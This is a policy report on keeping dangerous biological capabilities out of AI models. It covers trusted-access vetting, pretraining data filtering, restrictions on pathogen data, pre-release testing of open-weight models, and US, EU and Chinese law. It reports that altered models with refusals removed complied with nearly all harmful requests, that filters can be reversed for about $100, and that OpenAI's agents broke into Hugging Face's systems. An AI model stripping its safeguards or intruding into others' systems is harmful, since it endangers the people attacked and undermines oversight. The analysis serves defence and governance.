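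A company can argue that it may choose its customers like any other business, and that it knows its own model best. It can also act within days, while a new public licensing system might take years. These are good reasons for companies to run the first schemes. They become less convincing as the models become more important to science, because a researcher who loses access to the only model that can do the work cannot buy a substitute, as they could with an ordinary product.

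The US government already vets people in a closely related area, access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that wants to keep certain of these agents must register with the government, appoint a responsible official and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal and other records. Approval lasts for up to three years, and rejected applicants can appeal. For the most dangerous organisms, employers must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for problems.

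This system has advantages that a company can't match, because the FBI can search records closed to private firms and the law sets out the reasons for excluding a person. AI companies could accept registration as good evidence that a laboratory is well run. They couldn't require it of everyone, since many biologists work only with data or harmless organisms, and foreign laboratories have no reason to register in the United States. Registration also controls who can hold a pathogen, and people need no licence to read about one. A similar licence for asking questions would cover many more people and raise harder issues of academic freedom.

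Anthropic's arrangements with the US government lie somewhere between private and public vetting. Officials may know that an apparently ordinary institute works for a weapons programme, and they can tell a company. But their involvement could worsen the problem for foreign scientists. A researcher in a country with poor relations with Washington may be unwilling to describe unpublished work in an application that US officials might read.

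### Commercial advantage

The companies that vet scientists also have a financial interest in science. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic has also started its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) describes a laboratory the company has opened near San Francisco, where Claude will control robots.

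A biotechnology firm that applies to use Mythos may therefore have to describe its plans to a company working on similar problems, while Anthropic's own scientists can use the model without an outsider's approval. Anthropic says it is not competing with pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Deutscher suggests Anthropic may plan to license its discoveries to them instead of selling drugs itself. Drug companies would then be its customers, but Anthropic could still compete with smaller firms that make their money by licensing discoveries.

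Some critics suspect that restricted release is a form of advertising. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says some observers see Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. The article still considers it reasonable to offer one limited version and one with safeguards. It objects more to Anthropic's decision to make Fable 5 worse at helping developers build technology that might compete with Anthropic's own.

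Restrictions also cost Anthropic money, because biologists who can't use Fable for their research may pay a competitor. None of this coverage identifies an applicant whom Anthropic rejected to protect its own business. The conflict of interest still exists, but a company could reduce it at little expense by keeping applications away from its research staff and letting an outside auditor examine a sample of its refusals.

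### Common standards

People who are refused an answer by one company can take their questions to another, as the operator in the chikungunya case did. Marshall and colleagues call this "safeguard arbitrage" and propose their tiers as a minimum standard that each developer could adopt independently. Companies would then agree on which questions need a verified user, even if each still checked users in its own way.

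*Know Your Scientist* and Wybitul's framework deal more with users. Both would require verification for access to sensitive biology, and companies could turn either into a common procedure for deciding what counts as proof. A scientist might then apply once and show the result to several companies. This would help small laboratories most, because each application takes up a larger share of their time.

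As of early December 2026, the leading companies do not appear to have adopted any of these proposals as a common standard. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own forms, categories and security conditions, and neither company's published terms recognise the other's approvals.

Companies could also share the names of users they have banned. This would make it harder for someone like the chikungunya operator to move to another company, but it would make mistakes much more serious. If one company wrongly suspects a scientist today, the scientist can still use a rival's model, but a shared list could shut them out of every leading model at once. Companies would therefore need to let people see the accusation and challenge it before an independent reviewer. Common minimum standards for identity checks and account security would be a better place to start because they carry less of this risk.

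## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

A shared list of banned users works only if people need an account to use the model. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could close the operator's accounts because it ran the model. If the operator had downloaded an open-weight model instead, there would have been no account to close and no conversations for anybody to read. Most measures for such models have to be taken before the developer publishes the weights.

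### What a developer gives up on release

Classifiers and logging work only when users access a model through the company's servers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these controls and can also modify it to stop refusing requests.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework notes that a developer can publish a closed model later but can never withdraw a published one. This is a reason to wait when in doubt. A developer that waits six months and finds no problem has lost six months, but one that finds a problem after publishing can do very little about it.

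Few people can run the largest models themselves, because the models need a lot of expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore think the direct risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But a skilled team can alter a model and publish the result for less skilled people to download.

Many open-weight models answer dangerous questions even before anyone alters them. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its staff had listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and they tested 26 of these. They asked each question once, in text and with no follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of replies warned about the danger but gave the answer anyway. The graders judged that about a third of all replies gave real help with a weapon or an attack, beyond what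 an ordinary search would turn up. Models complied with 17% to 42% of requests, depending on the purpose the user claimed, which a model can't check.

Two of the 27 models had been altered to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among the rest, open-weight models were not consistently worse than closed ones, and one was among the two safest. The pilot is a rough measure, since it covered only a sixth of the listed misuses and the graders did not test whether anyone could have acted on the advice. Still, it suggests that an open-weight developer can release a cautious model, although keeping it cautious after release is harder.

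### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches. That lag is also an estimate of how long a restriction on a hosted model keeps an answer hard to get.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were eight points behind the best closed ones, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a more recent estimate for computer security, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured, using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks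 as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with published questions from tests with secret ones.

| What the tests measured | Estimated lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
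| Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, published questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows may differ because published questions, or similar ones, get into training data and raise the scores of models trained on them. If so, the true lag may be closer to the longer figure. The trend is also unclear. On AISI's tests, the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

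None of these estimates is for biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results. Still, four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so an open-weight model might match it between March and June 2027. It could take longer if Fable 5.2 was an unusually large advance. AISI saw a jump in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it does not assume that open-weight developers will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

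The value of the delay depends on how people use it. A software company can repair many flaws in four months if it has early access to the model that finds them. Biological defences take longer to build. Research is also slow. The Active Site trial of novices began in June 2025, and its results came out about eight months later. If researchers began such a trial on the day a hosted model came out, an open-weight model might well match the hosted model before they published.

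A delay that repeats with each generation is still useful, because the strongest current abilities are never available without safeguards. But it only postpones the spread of any particular ability. To prevent the spread, open-weight models would have to lack the hazardous knowledge.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of that idea. They wanted to produce a model that knew little about the biology most relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal. For safety, they used harmless specialist knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

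To filter the training data, the researchers first used a simple program to search every document for a list of technical terms. More than 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The program flagged the rest. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a lighter version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that contained only ordinary biology. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from about 9% to 5%. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

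O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, identical except for their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but a model could score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

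The researchers then tested whether the effect of the filtering would last by training the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. It also withstood further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid the safeguard used for comparison. Businesses often retrain open-weight models on their own documents, so they could destroy a fragile safeguard by accident.

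An attacker can still teach a filtered model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, and later researchers put the computing cost at under $100 for anyone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need rarer expertise. Anyone able to assemble such a collection and judge its quality would probably already be a specialist. Filtering should therefore hinder beginners much more than it hinders a state programme.

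### When the user supplies the text

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An AI agent that searches the web can find such information itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that when information is this easy to find, people can look it up themselves, so the model adds little. One result from the trials with novices supports them, since models gave no advantage on the design problem for which everyone received the key paper at the start. But a model does more than find documents, and nobody seems to have measured how well a filtered model can reason from specialist papers it is given.

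Adding a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped the filtered models from answering from text they were given. But none of the combinations worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

For hosted models, the same weakness could be an advantage. A company could train one filtered model for everybody and keep the hazardous papers in a separate library that only verified scientists could connect to the model. An attacker who got past the classifiers or stole the weights would then have a model without the hazardous knowledge. This would suit trusted access, although a model may reason less well about material it looks up than about material it learned in training.

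Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed offensive text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost any part of its training data, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents.

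### Experiments since Deep Ignorance

Several groups have used the method in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from a useful article that contained one dangerous paragraph. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, and they tried to preserve the models' knowledge of the rest of biology.

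The filter was tested on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and worked better on the larger ones. At the largest size, the filtered model was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead was only as effective as cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. The filtered model scored near chance on medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It could also still learn to refuse medical questions, despite concern that a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise it.

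Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated this with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore its medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences in the way that chatbots learn from text. As the models were made larger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter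 was therefore selective, but most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for some other families there was hardly any.

The loss was also cheap to reverse. Even for the largest model tested, which had three billion parameters, it took only the missing sequences and about $80 of computing. The cost rose with the size of the model, but it would have to be far higher to stop a determined laboratory. An attacker would also find the data more easily than in the case O'Brien and colleagues describe, because many viral sequences are in public databases.

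None of these models was larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. The leading open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, over a hundred times as many as these. Filters worked better on larger models in both text and proteins, which is encouraging, but a much more capable model might also infer the missing facts from the textbooks and related research left in its training data. To settle this, a developer would have to either train a leading model twice, with and without the filter, which is very expensive, or filter its next model and publish how well it still answers questions on the filtered topics.

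Developers have said little about their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering hazardous text, but none gave details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Even some new models have only basic filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

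A developer also has to choose how much science to leave out of the training data. Marshall and colleagues would remove only the narrowest of their three tiers, which is a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. That is far less than the 8% of all documents that the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed, and most vaccine researchers would be unaffected. But a narrow filter has to be precise, and dangerous facts may appear in passing in papers on other subjects. Filtering single passages, as Rathi and Radford did, looks like the most promising way to get that precision.

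There is also a political objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods could remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model. Users might never notice, because a model that lacks a fact doesn't refuse to discuss it. Developers could answer much of this objection by publishing the categories of material they remove, even where they can't publish the documents.

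### Restricting new biological data

If attackers can download the data that a developer left out of a model's training, they can train the model on it themselves. Some scientists therefore want to restrict access to the most hazardous data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations limit access to a narrow set of data about pathogens.

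*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, defines five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. A dataset's level depends on how much it would help an AI model learn a dangerous skill, not on whether a person could misuse the data directly. A table of thousands of measurements may mean little to a human reader but contain what a model needs to learn how changes to a virus affect its behaviour.

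News reports overstated the support for this scheme. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which would treat some biological data like sensitive health records, and Iraola Iribarren (2026) gave a similar account for Euronews. According to the *Science* article, the researchers endorsed a broader appeal to prevent the use of AI for purposes such as making bioweapons. The appeal, which called for a system of data access control, followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. The article's five-level proposal came later, so the signatures show support for controlling access to data but not for the five levels.

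The proposal applies only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. It would therefore not have stopped Maiwald and colleagues from restoring their models' performance. Its value depends on whether future experiments will produce data much more dangerous than what is public now. This seems likely, because laboratories are automating and can measure the effects of far more mutations than before.

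The restrictions would mainly burden scientists, who are used to sharing such data freely and whose journals often require it. Waiting for permission would do the most harm during an outbreak. Somebody also has to maintain the secure systems for years, and university laboratories get little credit for doing so. These burdens are tolerable if the restricted set stays small, but officials will face more criticism for missing a dangerous dataset than for restricting a harmless one, so they will tend to restrict too much. Reviewing each restriction regularly, and making the data public unless someone justifies the restriction again, would counteract this.

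### Testing before release

Developers can't control what happens to a downloadable model after release, so they need to know the worst that could happen. Because attackers will alter the model, developers need to test more than the published version. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retrain the model themselves, as an attacker would, to be as dangerous as they can make it, and compare the result with what is already available.

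In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests. Before publishing it, OpenAI also trained versions of the model for biological and cyber misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a Tsinghua University thesis, summarises the biological results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The leading Chinese open-weight models scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, and the best models of any kind were within five points of the estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability, but that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, and published it in August.

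*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) objects that this standard shifts as other models are released, which is the weakness of any test of marginal risk. OpenAI also set the test, ran it and judged the result without outside oversight. But within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. A company that had held its model back would have lost customers to them and prevented little harm.

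Tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian parliament in a speech that Zhang quotes. Attackers may have better data than the testers or think of something new after the release. Zhang proposes that developers state before testing what kind of attacker they have in mind, including skills, money and time. Others could then at least check a result such as "no significant help to a biology graduate with six months and $50,000" (an invented example).

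Tse and colleagues would also hold open-weight models to a stricter standard, ruling out publication at a lower level of ability than they would rule out a hosted service. They sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model even if the risk from altered versions is acceptable only because those versions are weak. Yellow-zone models get a restricted or gradual release, and the release of red-zone models is suspended. The principle is sound, but they leave the boundaries to an overall judgement that includes how well society could cope with misuse. A company under commercial pressure could easily judge in its own favour.

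Tech Against Terrorism demands that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. It knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test, although OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came close. The test would cost little compared with training the model. If the refusals were easy to remove, the developer would have to defend the release based on the information the model can provide, which is a better way to judge it.

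### Staged release and hosting sites

A developer can widen access to a model gradually before publishing it. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Because the model had dual-use abilities, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have halted the release at any stage before it published the weights.

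A staged release gives defenders a temporary head start. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster. Most biological risks have no equivalent response, so for biology the early stages are mainly useful for finding out whether the weights should stay private.

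Another option is to let only approved institutions download the weights. This would serve researchers who need to examine the inside of a model, but a single leak would have the same effect as publishing the weights. As an illustration, if 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of losing control of their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 87%. With ten institutions, it would be about 10%. A stolen login to a hosted model does much less harm, because the company can cancel the login.

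Once a model's weights are public, only the sites that distribute models and the cloud companies that run them can still control access. Tse and colleagues suggest that these businesses take over jobs the developer can no longer do, such as checking who their customers are and watching for misuse. The sites could refuse to list versions whose makers advertise the removal of safeguards. At present, people who upload altered versions don't reliably carry over the developer's restrictions on use.

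Cloud companies may be the more useful of the two. Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models, so most users have to rent it, and the company that rents it out can ask questions. For any given level of ability, though, users will not need to rent for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card trailed the best closed models by a year or less. If the leading open-weight models trail by four months and those that run on home computers trail by twelve, duties on cloud companies would add about eight months to the delay that controls on hosted models provide. An attacker could also rent hardware in a country without such duties.

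Tse and colleagues also discuss hidden marks in a model's weights, which could help investigators trace an altered copy to its source. People can remove the marks with some effort, and tracing the model would not identify the person who used it. Some researchers are working on weights that run only on authorised hardware, but nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model.

### The case for openness

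Open weights make some safety research possible. To learn how a model represents a dangerous subject, researchers have to examine its internal workings, which hosted services don't show them. AISI, whose job includes warning about open-weight models, also uses them for its own research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study the inside of a network that lacks certain knowledge. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

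Users of an open-weight model can keep confidential data on their own machines. They can also rely on the model to stay the same, because the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. A company that hosts a model may replace it while a scientist is halfway through a long study that depends on it.

Competition from open-weight models also limits the power of the companies that run trusted-access schemes. A researcher whom OpenAI and Anthropic both turn away can still use an open-weight model a few months older without approval. This matters most to the small laboratories and poorer countries that those schemes serve badly. Open-weight models can also cost less. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $1 with a somewhat weaker model from DeepSeek.

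The total economic value of open-weight AI is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they acknowledge there is little direct evidence for open-weight AI.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

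The argument from defence is even weaker in biology. The people who develop vaccines and monitor outbreaks mostly work for institutions that can confirm their identity, so they could get the hazardous details through trusted access while attackers could not. The exceptions are honest laboratories in countries that the companies exclude, which have good reason to object.

Open models would keep nearly all their benefits without detailed knowledge of how to cause an epidemic. A business that wants privacy, a university studying how models reason and a start-up that can't afford Claude would lose almost nothing if developers left Marshall and colleagues' narrowest tier out of the training data. This makes the trade-off less severe than a simple choice between open and closed models. The case for publishing the weights is strong when a model is too weak to help an attacker much even after retraining.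 But if a model is as capable in biology as Mythos, a filter that costs $100 to reverse is not enough to justify publication, and the developer should keep the weights private until it has a better safeguard.

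## What do laws and governments require of developers?

No US statute written for AI requires a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private or to make the model refuse questions about weapons. California requires the largest developers to assess such dangers and publish what they are doing about them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union also requires developers to reduce these dangers. The US government tests some models before release, but officially only with the developer's consent.

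A hypothetical American company, Alder, with revenues of $2 billion a year, illustrates how much these differences matter. Alder trained its general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the model answers every CBRN question as fully as it can. Alder plans to sell access to the model as a hosted service with no filters.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the most duties. Alder is one of these developers, so all of the duties apply to it.

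The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. One way is to give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. Alder can therefore ignore an answer that repeats a textbook, but it can't excuse an answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The law is less clear about an answer that combines facts from forty public papers. The words "substantially similar form" suggest that the exclusion doesn't cover such an answer, though a court might disagree.

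Alder must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It may leave out details to protect public safety, and it would need to, because a full account of what the model gets right about nerve agents would be hazardous.

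None of this obliges Alder to withhold an answer, but the law requires it to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Alder promised in its framework to block CBRN answers, selling the unfiltered model would be illegal. If it wrote that it had assessed the risk and saw no need for filters, the sale might well be legal. A developer therefore has a legal reason to promise little, although doing so might put off customers and insurers.

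SB 53's duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But misuse by a customer counts as an incident only once it has caused harm, and a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 therefore does not seem to require Alder to report a customer it finds planning an attack.

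Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of Alder's yearly revenue.

An older federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), comes closer to forbidding answers. It bans teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. Alder doesn't know what its anonymous customers intend, so ordinary sales would probably not break this law either.

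### New York and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Alder would have had trouble defending its model under that rule. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated, which replaced the ban with duties close to California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce them, so New York may eventually require more of developers than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

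Congress could pass a law that overrides both laws, which is called preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so overturning one would still take a court or Congress.

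Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed. Later bills in both chambers would also override state laws, but none appears to have passed by early December 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. For now, Alder has to comply with state laws.

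### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it (including by simulating attacks), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

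Unlike the state laws, the Act requires developers to mitigate risks. It does not specify how, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign the code must always examine four risks, one of which is that a model could enable CBRN attacks or accidents. They have to assess whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the harm they could do. They set the acceptable level of risk in advance and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

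The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers, limiting early access to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first. A company doesn't have to use any particular safeguard. Signing the code is also voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

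Alder could argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker. If that isn't true, selling it in Europe without restrictions would probably breach Article 55. The Commission could ask Alder to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and could fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, the maximum would be 3%, or $60 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026.

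The weakness of the European approach is that the developer sets its own acceptable level of risk and does much of the testing. A regulator who disagrees with the developer needs enough weapons expertise to explain why.

### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates answers more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain the model and report the matter. It must also act against customers who use the service to commit crimes. The measures don't name CBRN weapons, but instructions for making one would presumably count as illegal content, so Alder could not lawfully offer its service in China.

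These rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to that public. A Chinese company that runs a filtered chatbot at home can therefore publish weights without the filter for foreigners without breaking these rules.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the UK government's role as more institutionalised than the US government's.

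### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June, Trump issued a weaker version of the executive order he had postponed in May. The Davis Wright Tremaine lawyers found only one substantive change, a cut in the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". It expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that developers still decide when to release their models.

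The order is about computer security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order would not cover Alder's model if the model were bad at hacking, even if it could answer any question about nerve agents.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude for nuclear risks. Alder does not have to submit its model to either body, and no statute would require it to change or delay the model after a bad result.

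### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the details of the voluntary scheme. They finished on time, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with the leading companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show it only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that it was still unpublished.

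Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and present a "national security risk", but neither term has a clear definition. If national security risk includes weapons as well as hacking, the framework might cover Alder's model after all. During the review, a model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff have limited access.

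A developer that disagrees with the government's judgement has no obvious remedy. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that a company can't challenge a decision it does not understand, and calls for written reasons and a way to appeal to another authority.

The scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that an export order in June forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Levi and colleagues expect milder pressure, such as a disadvantage in winning government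 contracts. So Alder's legal freedom to sell its model might not last long in practice, and Alder could not find out beforehand what would make officials intervene.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed further promises on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball found no way to enforce them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

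### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Alder's duties would change in some places if it published its weights, or if it were based abroad:

| Rules | If Alder published its weights | If Alder were a foreign company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Same duties, because deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it | No exemption |
| RAISE Act | Probably the same as in California | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
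| EU AI Act | Same duties for a model with systemic risk; weaker open models escape some paperwork | Same duties, plus a representative in the EU |
| China's Interim Measures | Not covered unless someone offers the model to the public in mainland China | Regulators can have an unlawful service blocked |
| US voluntary framework | Apparently excluded | Unclear |

The phrase about New York comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A law that covers foreign companies may be hard to enforce against those with no staff or assets in the state.

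The American exclusion of open-weight models is odd on safety grounds because, as Nolan points out, it exempts the models that worry the US government most, the Chinese ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some open-weight developers also have reservations about the exclusion, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

These laws also mostly don't cover people who remove refusals from published models. SB 53 applies to whoever used the computing power to train a model, and altering a model takes only a tiny fraction of that power. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change used more than about a third of the original computing power. Most of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face therefore come from people who have no duties under either law.

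### Proposals to go further

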